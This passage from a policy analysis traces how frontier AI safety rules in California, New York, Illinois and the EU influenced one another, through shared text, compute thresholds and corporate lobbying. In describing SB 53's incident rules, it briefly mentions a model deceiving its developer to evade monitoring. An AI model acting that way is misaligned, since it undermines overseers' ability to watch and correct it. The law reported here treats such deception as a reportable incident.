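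The terms also suggest that Illinois's drafters used both California's law and New York's. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk could have come from either state. Its reporting deadline and penalties match only New York's, but it protects whistleblowers, like California's law and unlike New York's.

### What Europe covers and the states leave out

CSIS concludes that the laws converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. The EU's rules cover more models because their threshold is lower. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU's strictest rules cover about eighteen models and the state laws cover three.

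Two companies is far fewer than the five to eight that Brookings expected SB 53 to cover. Two is probably an undercount, because a list of finished models could easily miss a developer whom the statute covers. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold, and it counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

The lists of risks overlap more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour, and that the three state laws cover all of these except manipulation. According to CSIS, the Code also deals with risks to fundamental rights, which the state laws do not cover.

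The EU and the American states differ less over what developers must report than CSIS's comparison implies, though the EU's list is longer. CSIS finds the widest gap in the definition of a catastrophe. The states require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts the death of one person, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment. But the EU is defining a "serious incident", which a provider has to report. The American counterpart is a "critical safety incident", and its bar is much lower than 50 deaths. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt.

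If the states worked from the European rules, they left out the lower threshold, manipulation and fundamental rights, which are the most distinctively European parts.

### Where the compute threshold came from

President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds for AI models based on the computing used to train them. The order, issued in October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and negotiators in Brussels agreed on 10^25 that December. CSIS says the American figure became a benchmark for the negotiators but cites no document from the negotiations. The Europeans could have taken the method from Washington, since the order came first, but the dates don't show that they did.

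The link from the order to SB 1047 is somewhat better supported, because Inside Global Tech also traced concepts in the bill to the order. The shared number alone would be weak evidence, since legislators who want a round figure that covers only the largest models have just two or three powers of ten to choose from.

Two numbers are less likely than one to match by chance. SB 1047 combined a test of 10^26 operations with a training cost test of $100 million. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 53 cannot have been the source, because Senator Wiener did not add its transparency duties until July, and that version had no cost test. New York probably took the pair from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier. If so, drafters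 can copy a bill that never became law, contrary to what the theory of imitation predicts.

They may have copied its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too, since the original RAISE Act had that. But coincidence is more plausible here. CSIS points out that 72 hours is a common deadline for reporting data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure, so both states could have taken it from those rules.

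Similar numbers can also come from a shared event. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing for them cost at least $5 million. Michigan's bill also has a $5 million threshold. CSIS connects both to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost about $6 million. Drafters in the two states who wanted to cover that model could have independently chosen $5 million as a round number just below its cost. New York later dropped its provision.

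California's records show that one idea came from Europe. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. The group warned against relying on one fixed threshold and pointed to the AI Act as an example of flexibility. Under the Act, the regulator can also consider a model's number of users, the size of its training data or its performance on tests, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to dangerous models below the threshold.

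The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced this passage in its analysis of SB 53 for a hearing on 16 July. The committee said the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". At that stage, SB 53 would have let the attorney general rewrite the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. The committee also noted that the bill's threshold was ten times the EU's and matched SB 1047's, so its members had the EU figure available when they kept California's.

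This is good evidence that an idea crossed the Atlantic, but not that any wording did. It is weaker evidence that California needed the EU's example. SB 1047 had a similar feature a year earlier, when the same committee's analysis proposed letting a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Wiener could have arrived at the attorney general's power by revising the old bill.

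According to a later California Legislature analysis, the final amendments removed this power and the audit, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology now recommends to the Legislature each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that fits the statute's purposes, but it has no corresponding duty to align with the EU.

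### Where the duty to publish a safety framework came from

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any legislature required them, and California's legislators openly built on that work. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047 as requiring basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices". In 2025 his office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The same connection appears in the statute's findings. This is the most clearly documented link in the history of these laws, and it runs from companies to a legislature rather than between legislatures.

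The 20 March 2024 version of SB 1047 already required developers to adopt safeguards and policies against critical harms (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The companies signed the Seoul commitments in May, so those commitments cannot be the source of the bill's requirement, though they may have influenced later laws.

California and the EU then finished their texts at almost the same time. The version of SB 53 that first required developers to publish a safety protocol dates from 8 July 2025, and the Commission received the final Code two days later. Neither text could have been the model for the other, although people in California could have followed the Code's drafting.

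The Code and SB 53 have similar contents, which could have several explanations. Under the Code, developers define tiers of risk according to what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. Under SB 53, they describe the thresholds, possibly in several tiers, at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One text could have influenced the other, but both could also have drawn on the leading companies' own policies, which already tied safety measures to thresholds of dangerous capability. CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared published company policies with the Code and found them well aligned. The study doesn't settle the direction of influence, because the companies also commented on the Code.

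Even a change of vocabulary that suggests European influence may have another explanation. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 both used the term "safety and security protocol". By September SB 53 used "frontier AI framework" instead, and the Code, which had come out in between, uses "Safety and Security Framework". But Anthropic had also called its proposal a framework, and the word is common enough that the drafters could have chosen it without copying anyone.

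### Did the rules evolve together?

CSIS argues that the frameworks "evolved together" between autumn 2023 and 2025, because many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in several processes at once. It concludes that the convergence probably did not come from a Brussels effect, and adds that the first internationally influential document on frontier AI was Biden's order.

The history of SB 1047 supports this, because the bill's boldest proposals originated in California rather than the EU. Negotiators in Brussels never seriously considered compulsory shutdown or duties for companies that rent out computing power, and governments in the Council were reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

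The committee's remark about the AI Act counts against the strongest version of the thesis, since it shows how an idea passed from Brussels to Sacramento. CSIS also allows that EU policy may have had some influence. The evidence for influence in the opposite direction is weaker. A clear case of the EU borrowing from an American state would have supported Crum, but these texts contain none. The closest is the claim about the 10^26 benchmark, which concerns the White House, not a state.

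Among the states, the text moved in an identifiable direction, from California to New York and then Illinois, so joint evolution is a poor description there too. CSIS describes this separately as a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards a mild version of SB 53 once it was available.

A more basic problem is that both the thesis and rival explanations predict similar laws. Legislatures that never communicated would pass similar laws if each wrote the companies' existing practices into statute. Company safety policies could be the shared source for the AI laws, as a Council of Europe convention may have been for privacy laws.

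China offers a partial check, because its rules developed largely outside the processes that CSIS describes. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development. Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions", but they do not test that independence, and they mention a Chinese report that refers to frameworks from the EU, Britain and the major developers. Chinese law does not yet require safety frameworks, so their paper recommends them. The case is weak evidence that company practice can spread without copied laws.

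CSIS also has a practical reason to play down Europe's role. It wants a federal administration that dislikes regulation to build on the state laws, and it urges that administration not to see them as imported European rules. Judging by the texts, the thesis is still roughly right about influence across the Atlantic, where a few ideas crossed but almost no wording did, but it is misleading about the states, where one legislature's text replaced another's.

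### California's wording in New York's law

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the two laws clause by clause. They define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in the same way. Their requirements for a transparency report are also the same, except that New York left out a sentence encouraging developers to follow best practice. New York exempts universities and limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated in the state.

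To reach the shared wording, New York had to drop two tests from the final text of the RAISE Act. The original bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained when SB 53 passed.

The legislative findings are even more revealing, because nobody needs to harmonise them. California's begin by declaring that the state leads the world in AI through companies large and small and its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's make the same claim about New York in the same words. California then lists the benefits of AI, including advances in medicine, climate science, and "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York's drafters changed climate science to climate modelling but kept wildfire forecasting and prevention.

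Software can measure this kind of copying. A common method counts how many characters one would have to delete or insert to turn one sentence into another, and divides by the total length of both:

similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) ÷ (characters in both sentences)

The California and New York laws each have a sentence requiring large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The two sentences are close in length, at 292 and 299 characters respectively, including spaces and punctuation. California's ends by requiring a description of how the developer "approaches" ten listed matters, while New York's requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten.

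- Adding "in detail" and a space takes 10 insertions.
- Turning "approaches" into "handles" takes 7 deletions and 4 insertions, since the letters a, e and s can stay.

That makes 21 edits in 591 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 21/591, or 96%. To detect a sentence copied into a longer passage, some studies use a variant called the partial ratio, which slides the shorter sentence along the longer one and scores the best-fitting stretch. For this pair the partial ratio is 95%.

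The score measures wording, not legal effect. Gluck thinks "handles" might signal a slightly greater expectation that developers put their plans into practice, but that the change may have no substance. Inserting "not" after "shall" would reverse the meaning of California's sentence and still leave a similarity of 99%. The EU's and California's compute thresholds differ by one digit. Conversely, a drafter who took a whole idea from another law and reworded it would get a low score.

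### Computer searches of state bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used the partial ratio to look for copying in 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, was a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. Between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, members of Congress introduced 240 of the bills and state legislators introduced the rest.

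The researchers searched for the influence of three model bills, which are templates that an outside group writes for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). The researchers used a program to split every text into sentences, ignoring those with fewer than ten words. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences each matched a sentence in the bill by 80% or more.

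| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is 25 matches among 1,804 bills. The method works on known cases. It found that the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence, apart from a missing part on data security. It also recovered most of the six state bills that journalists had linked to Workday, though one from Connecticut fell below the cutoff, and it found one in Oklahoma that the journalists had not listed. A slightly different cutoff would therefore have given slightly different totals.

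States may copy from each other often despite the small totals. Pham and colleagues compared bills only with three templates, so a law that borrowed heavily from a neighbour but not from a template would not appear in the table. Neither the AI Act nor SB 1047 was among the templates.

In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim (2025) compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Legislators reintroduced their own bills in later sessions and filed near-duplicates within the same session. Bills in different states used similar rhetoric, but text from one state seldom reappeared in another state's later session, where one would expect to see a legislature learning from an earlier law. Kim concludes that similarity often reflects legislative routine and political signalling rather than direct diffusion. *Patterns of Textual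 Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference summary from April 2026, covers a sample of the same size and period. It reports that copying between states is rare and consists mostly of definitions.

Legislators seldom share whole AI bills, but frontier laws look like an exception. New York took California's definitions, its findings, its list of ten matters for a safety framework and its rules on redactions. Because sharing on this scale is rare, it calls for a more specific explanation than drafting habit.

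The computer studies cannot provide one, because they hardly cover frontier models. The largest groups in the ACLU and Brown sample are 542 bills on deepfakes and other generated content and 531 on task forces, and none of the study's seven categories is about frontier safety. The studies also came too early. Pham and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2025, before New York passed the RAISE Act and before SB 53 gained its transparency duties, and Kim's dissertation is dated a month before Newsom signed SB 53. The clearest copying, in New York's rewrite and in Illinois, happened in 2026.

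No one seems to have published a comparison of European and American frontier rules that uses text-matching software. CSIS and Zhang and colleagues compared them by reading. A search for matching sentences would probably find very little, even if there had been a lot of borrowing, because the two sides use different vocabularies. The AI Act refers to "providers" of models with "systemic risk", while SB 53 refers to "large frontier developers" and "catastrophic risk". The flexible threshold that California's committee traced to the AI Act reached the bill through an expert report and was reworded, so such a search would have missed it. To find more cases like that, researchers would have to list each requirement in successive drafts on both sides, date its first appearance, and then look for its source in committee papers and correspondence.

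## What companies and trade associations told each legislature

Companies and trade associations use letters, hearings and lobby registers to state what they want from legislators and why. These records are slightly better evidence of why a legislator voted for a statute than its text, which seldom shows the reasons. If the same organisations give legislators in Brussels and Sacramento the same reasons, arguments may be carrying over between Europe and the United States even where the laws don't share wording.

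Lobbying records vary in detail. Lobbyists in Germany, whose government votes on EU law in the Council, must enter their aims in a public register. Google Germany's entry on the EU's Code of Practice, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), includes six papers totalling 130 pages, with the date and recipient of each. OpenAI Ireland's *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026) has one sentence about establishing innovative and competitive AI regulation, and no papers. California's records also have gaps. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists the organisations with registered positions on the bill, but OpenAI is not among them, although it had written to the governor about state AI rules a month earlier.

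Even a complete record shows only that an organisation was present, what it asked for and sometimes what it spent. If a later draft includes a change the organisation requested, other organisations or the legislators themselves may have wanted it too.

### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked him to have California treat frontier developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had committed to working with one such agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks.

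Under this kind of rule, known as a safe harbour, the state treats a company that meets one condition as having met the rest. Lehane proposed that signing the Code be enough to qualify by the European route, so California would not have had to check whether a developer kept its promises. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code, and with its CAISI commitment it could probably have qualified by both routes before SB 53 became law. Meta, which refused to sign, could still have qualified through a federal agreement.

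Lehane's main reason was that the Code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and security expertise. Chinese developers, he said, would probably ignore state laws that their American competitors had to obey. He also asked the state to spare smaller developers the compliance costs that large ones can afford.

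The proposal would have left a seven-month period in which neither California nor the EU could fine a signatory to the Code over any frontier model, because SB 53 took effect that long before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Code's requirements were often stricter than SB 53's, with a lower compute threshold and a longer list of risks. But incident reports under the Code go to Brussels, and California's Office of Emergency Services would have had no right to them.

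In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous blogger nomadsvagabonds accused OpenAI of asking for substitution and calling it harmonisation. Governments that harmonise their rules align definitions and paperwork but keep their own power to enforce. Under substitution, a company that complies with one framework no longer has to comply with the other. The blogger also objected that the Code is voluntary, that CAISI's agreements are bespoke and need not be public, and that there was no comprehensive federal law for California to defer to. Several quotations in the post do not match the letter's wording, but the post describes the central request accurately. It probably goes too far in calling public disclosure under the Code optional, since CSIS listed publishing a safety framework among the duties that the Code shares with SB 53.

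The day after Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) published a summary for a wider audience that gave Europe less emphasis. The letter had put the Code first and mentioned standards adopted by leading democracies, "including the US and EU". The summary opened with the danger of a patchwork of state laws, put federal agreements first, and named the EU only once. Federal officials were attacking European AI rules at the time, so OpenAI may have expected those rules to appeal more to a Democratic governor than to readers in Washington.

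California did not adopt the European option. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the final bill kept only the narrow federal equivalence for incident reporting, which a testing agreement with CAISI would not satisfy. Large developers must also describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, so they can reuse work done for the Code, but they still have to publish the result in California. The committee reported that legislators had raised the bill's revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. This change is consistent with OpenAI's request on behalf of smaller developers, but the committee did not attribute it to OpenAI.

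New York and Illinois also preferred federal equivalence. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that both accept a designated federal standard, and that Illinois requires that standard to include outside audits as rigorous as its own. Illinois's SB 3444, which would have accepted EU safety requirements in place of its own publication duties, was the closest match to OpenAI's European option, but the state enacted SB 315 instead. By then OpenAI had changed its approach. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company endorsed the framework common to the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

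### What OpenAI asked of Europe

In its earliest known requests to the EU, OpenAI asked for a narrower law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they feared the AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper sent that September, the company argued that GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on the companies that chose such uses.

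OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It asked for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and for permission to make urgent safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first.

The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave foundation models a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. She was right, but larger companies had asked for much the same, and the records do not show whose request mattered. OpenAI said that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers. Parliament's text was only its negotiating position. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the Brussels campaign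 group Corporate Europe Observatory, described how technology companies, with support from major member states, kept pushing to limit the rules on foundation models in the final negotiations.

OpenAI's public position sounded quite different in Washington and in Europe. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and later withdrew the threat. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want licences for a few future systems and still object to strict duties on its current ones. But the American agency was hypothetical, so supporting it imposed no duties on OpenAI, while the European bill was close to becoming law.

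By 2025 the scope of the Act was settled, and OpenAI's requests had shifted to the burden of compliance. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it would sign the Code if the member states' AI Board approved the current version. It asked the EU to keep compliance simple for European start-ups and to consider how regulation affected the supply of energy and training data. It also offered to help build data centres and listed its safety practices as proof that it already followed the Code's principles.

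OpenAI made two of these arguments in Sacramento, the appeal on behalf of start-ups and the claim that its existing commitments should be enough. It had also made the second argument in 2022, when it called its own risk controls "industry-leading" and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Only its treatment of European law changed, from a burden that legislators in Brussels should lighten to a law good enough to replace California's own rules.

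### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google left a more detailed record of its objections in Europe. On 17 February 2025, it sent Germany's finance ministry a two-page paper on the Code's second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. In California, Google registered no position on SB 53, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. CCIA wrote a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet, another trade association. The table compares Google's objections with the parts of the letter that the Assembly committee quoted.

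| Subject | Google on the Code | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Code revives ideas that legislators rejected when they wrote the AI Act | The bill departs from the findings of Newsom's expert group |
| Disclosure | It exposes trade secrets and creates security risks | It exposes trade secrets and could help criminals and foreign adversaries |
| Frequency of reports | Six-monthly reports keep staff from core business | Quarterly summaries of internal risks are unnecessary |
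| Modified models | The rules burden companies that fine-tune models | Developers should not answer for changes that others make |
| Outside assessment | It exposes intellectual property and causes bottlenecks | Not raised, since legislators had already removed the audit |

The two lists of objections are similar, but almost any company would cite trade secrets and paperwork against almost any disclosure rule, so lobbyists in California could have raised these objections without borrowing them from Brussels. Both sets of lobbyists also appealed to a local authority. Google cited the AI Act, while the associations cited the California expert group, and the quoted passages of the California letter do not mention Europe.

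The industry disagreed even within California. OpenAI asked the state to exempt smaller developers, while the trade associations complained that SB 53 gave them too little attention, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model.

Google decided to sign the Code on 30 July 2025 but kept its objections. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports that these included concerns about copyright, the exposure of trade secrets and delays in approval. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed with strong reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

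Meta was more hostile. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Oueslati works on AI policy at The Future Society, a think tank. They argue that because the Commission treated American signatures as the measure of the Code's success, companies could threaten not to sign in order to weaken it. Meta registered no position of its own on SB 53, although it belongs to CCIA. Meta fought more openly in Europe, but this does not prove that it objected less to California's bill.

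Anthropic supported the rules in both places. PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI code amid compliance concerns* names it among the companies backing the Code, and it wrote to California's legislators in favour of SB 53. It said it would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before Washington acted. The bill would require what Anthropic and several rivals already did, so none of them could gain an advantage by cutting back on safety. Anthropic contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, yet the Code it backed is more prescriptive than SB 53, notably on outside evaluation. The parts of its letter that the committee quoted do not mention the Code.

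### Who had access to the drafting of the Code

The fullest account of lobbying on the Code is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a spring 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. They interviewed participants in the drafting, some anonymously, and read confidential papers that companies had sent to EU governments.

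They found that companies that build models had much more access than other organisations. About 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The model companies attended separate workshops with the experts chairing the drafting groups. Fifteen of the invited companies were American, nearly half of the total. The roughly 350 other organisations submitted questions through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves in meetings and did not receive the minutes of the companies' workshops. Campaign groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

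Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers, but the separate workshops gave developers a better opportunity to argue their case.

The investigation's strongest evidence concerns discrimination. The Code separated risks that developers had to assess from optional ones, and large-scale illegal discrimination was originally on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move it to the optional list. The third draft did so, though not necessarily because of their request. The two campaign groups conclude that the companies coordinated. The companies could instead have copied a third paper, such as one from a trade association, but they still would not have been writing independently.

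In a paper to the German finance ministry, Google asked that the Code require only "reasonable efforts" when developers check that others' datasets respect copyright. A few weeks later, the third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on such datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". "Reasonable efforts" is a standard legal phrase, so this match is weaker evidence than the identical wording from Google and Microsoft. Google also opposed compulsory outside assessment, but the final Code still requires it, with exceptions.

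Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the findings in Kroet's Euronews article, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. He said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for model developers, which his quoted reply does not address.

The campaign groups also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which was a partner of several American developers. The Centre for European Policy Studies had large technology companies as paying members. Wavestone did not answer questions about conflicts of interest, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators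 that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the two groups had nevertheless prepared a complaint to the EU Ombudsman.

Fortune (2025) reported in March that legislators who had worked on the AI Act also feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Because both were applying pressure at once, nobody can attribute the changes between drafts to the companies alone.

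### Spending and trade associations

SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. It also reports that in the first half of that year, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, most often about AI, and met members of the European Parliament about twice per working day. The spending figure covers every digital law, from advertising to app stores, and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. It shows that the companies could afford a large campaign on frontier models, but not how much they spent on one.

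In the United States, the industry can also spend money on elections. According to nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and allies pledged more than $100 million in 2025 to fight state AI regulation, following the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's campaign fund. That is more than twice what the five companies spent on lobbying in Brussels in a year, though a pledge and a year's spending are hard to compare. Neither SOMO nor Corporate Europe Observatory describes a similar election fund in Europe. American legislators may therefore face a political risk that European legislators do not, even when the same company makes the same argument to both.

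Some trade associations work in both places, though not always on AI. CCIA opposed SB 53 unless amended, and had earlier fought the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, in Brussels. Chamber of Progress, an American technology group, opposed SB 53 outright. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a 2026 collection of accusations and replies, connects Chamber of Progress with lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed EU consumer law, an accusation the group rejected. The collection also covers claims that technology companies and associations were behind the Commission's plan to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. The Centre invited CCIA to answer these claims, and CCIA declined to comment on a separate report about the Digital Fairness Act. These records link both associations to lobbying on both sides of the Atlantic, but do not show either of them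 making the same case about frontier models in both places.

### Europe as a warning

Industry groups and their allies used comparisons between Europe and the United States to warn lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic about AI regulation. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, warned that Europe risked falling further behind the United States and China. The Center for Data Innovation claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington whose funders include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In Washington, allies of these groups warned that the United States could end up like Europe.

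Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, made the American version of the argument to a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025, as Gross reports in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*. Thierer said that American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of overzealous European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local rules. He also said that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it adopted policies like the EU's.

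The argument depends on the claim that regulation caused Europe's weakness in AI. The AI Act can hardly have caused it, since the Act had been in force for about nine months and its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Gross that Europe's main problems were a shortage of finance and a weaker market for technology workers. At the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan pointed to American immigration policy, lenient bankruptcy laws and tolerance of risk. Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, gave the argument more credit. He saw the Act as part of a longer European preference for privacy and transparency, including the 2018 data protection regulation, that had probably held back some innovation on the continent. Thierer's case is stronger if it rests on that longer history, but it then provides little evidence about what a law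 like SB 53 would do.

Sixteen months later ITIF published Nagrath (2026), *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, which argues that the Act already hurts the United States, whether or not Congress copies it. American companies supply most of the models used in Europe, so they bear most of the compliance costs. Chinese companies sell little there, so they bear almost none and can spend the money they save on catching up. Thierer wanted Congress to avoid European rules, whereas Nagrath wants Europe to simplify them.

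American companies bear most of the costs largely because they have most of the customers. A Chinese developer with the same sales would face the same duties. Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European traffic, which suggests that the rules have not driven them out.

Nagrath's calculation of the fines also needs a correction for frontier models. Nagrath applies the Act's highest fine, 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, to Microsoft, but that ceiling is for prohibited uses of AI. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 sets it at 3%. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so the maximum would be about $8.5 billion rather than $19.7 billion. Only the higher figure exceeds Microsoft's AI revenue, which was running at $13 billion a year. The lower one is still a large potential fine for one part of a company's business, especially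 as some of the $13 billion comes from infrastructure that the Act does not regulate.

SOMO regards think tanks such as ITIF as amplifying the views of the companies that fund them. ITIF called that "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said that it had sometimes criticised technology companies or supported reforms they opposed. Both accounts could be true, since companies can fund think tanks whose conclusions they like without influencing those conclusions. The funding may help explain why American and European legislators hear this argument so often, but it does not make Nagrath's figures wrong.

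### Rules that already work elsewhere

Supporters of regulation can instead cite a foreign law as proof that companies can operate under similar rules. Trahan came close to this argument at the May hearing, saying that Americans would be "wise to study" Europe's approach to protecting consumers online. A year later Trahan co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act. Gadinis added that American companies say they already do much of what the AI Act requires, such as testing and reporting. It is hard to decide how much of this would satisfy a regulator.

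Nemitz and Oueslati make the argument more fully, and expect AI companies to comply with rules they first resist, as other companies have in Europe. Google once said that it could not handle requests under the right to erasure, which lets Europeans have personal data deleted, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Car manufacturers objected to tighter emission limits and then met them. These examples come from other industries and older laws. No frontier AI law had a record of enforcement in 2025, so supporters had as little direct evidence as Thierer did.

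That may be why SB 53's supporters relied mainly on what companies were already doing. Anthropic cited its own safety policy and those of its competitors. The Assembly committee did discuss the AI Act, but as a source of ideas for defining which models to cover. It also compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. The comparison could help present SB 53 as moderate, because New York's bill still carried its original, much higher fines. But it was not evidence that either law would work.

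Opponents of state regulation also cited Europe to support their case. At the May hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that the EU had passed its law to prevent the kind of patchwork then developing among the American states. A legislator could accept this as an argument for a single national law while rejecting everything in the AI Act. In OpenAI's August letter, Lehane went further and used the content of European rules, as well as their uniformity, as a reason for California not to apply its own.

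## Experts and campaign groups active on both sides of the Atlantic

Official lists and signed letters show that scientists and campaigners also made their case in more than one place. It is much harder to show that they changed a law.

### Who took part where

The European Commission announced which 13 experts would lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the list with each expert's role. The nearest Californian equivalent is the list of contributors to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the work of Governor Newsom's expert group. Four of the 13 are on both lists. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel helped write the report, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung were among 24 reviewers of a draft.

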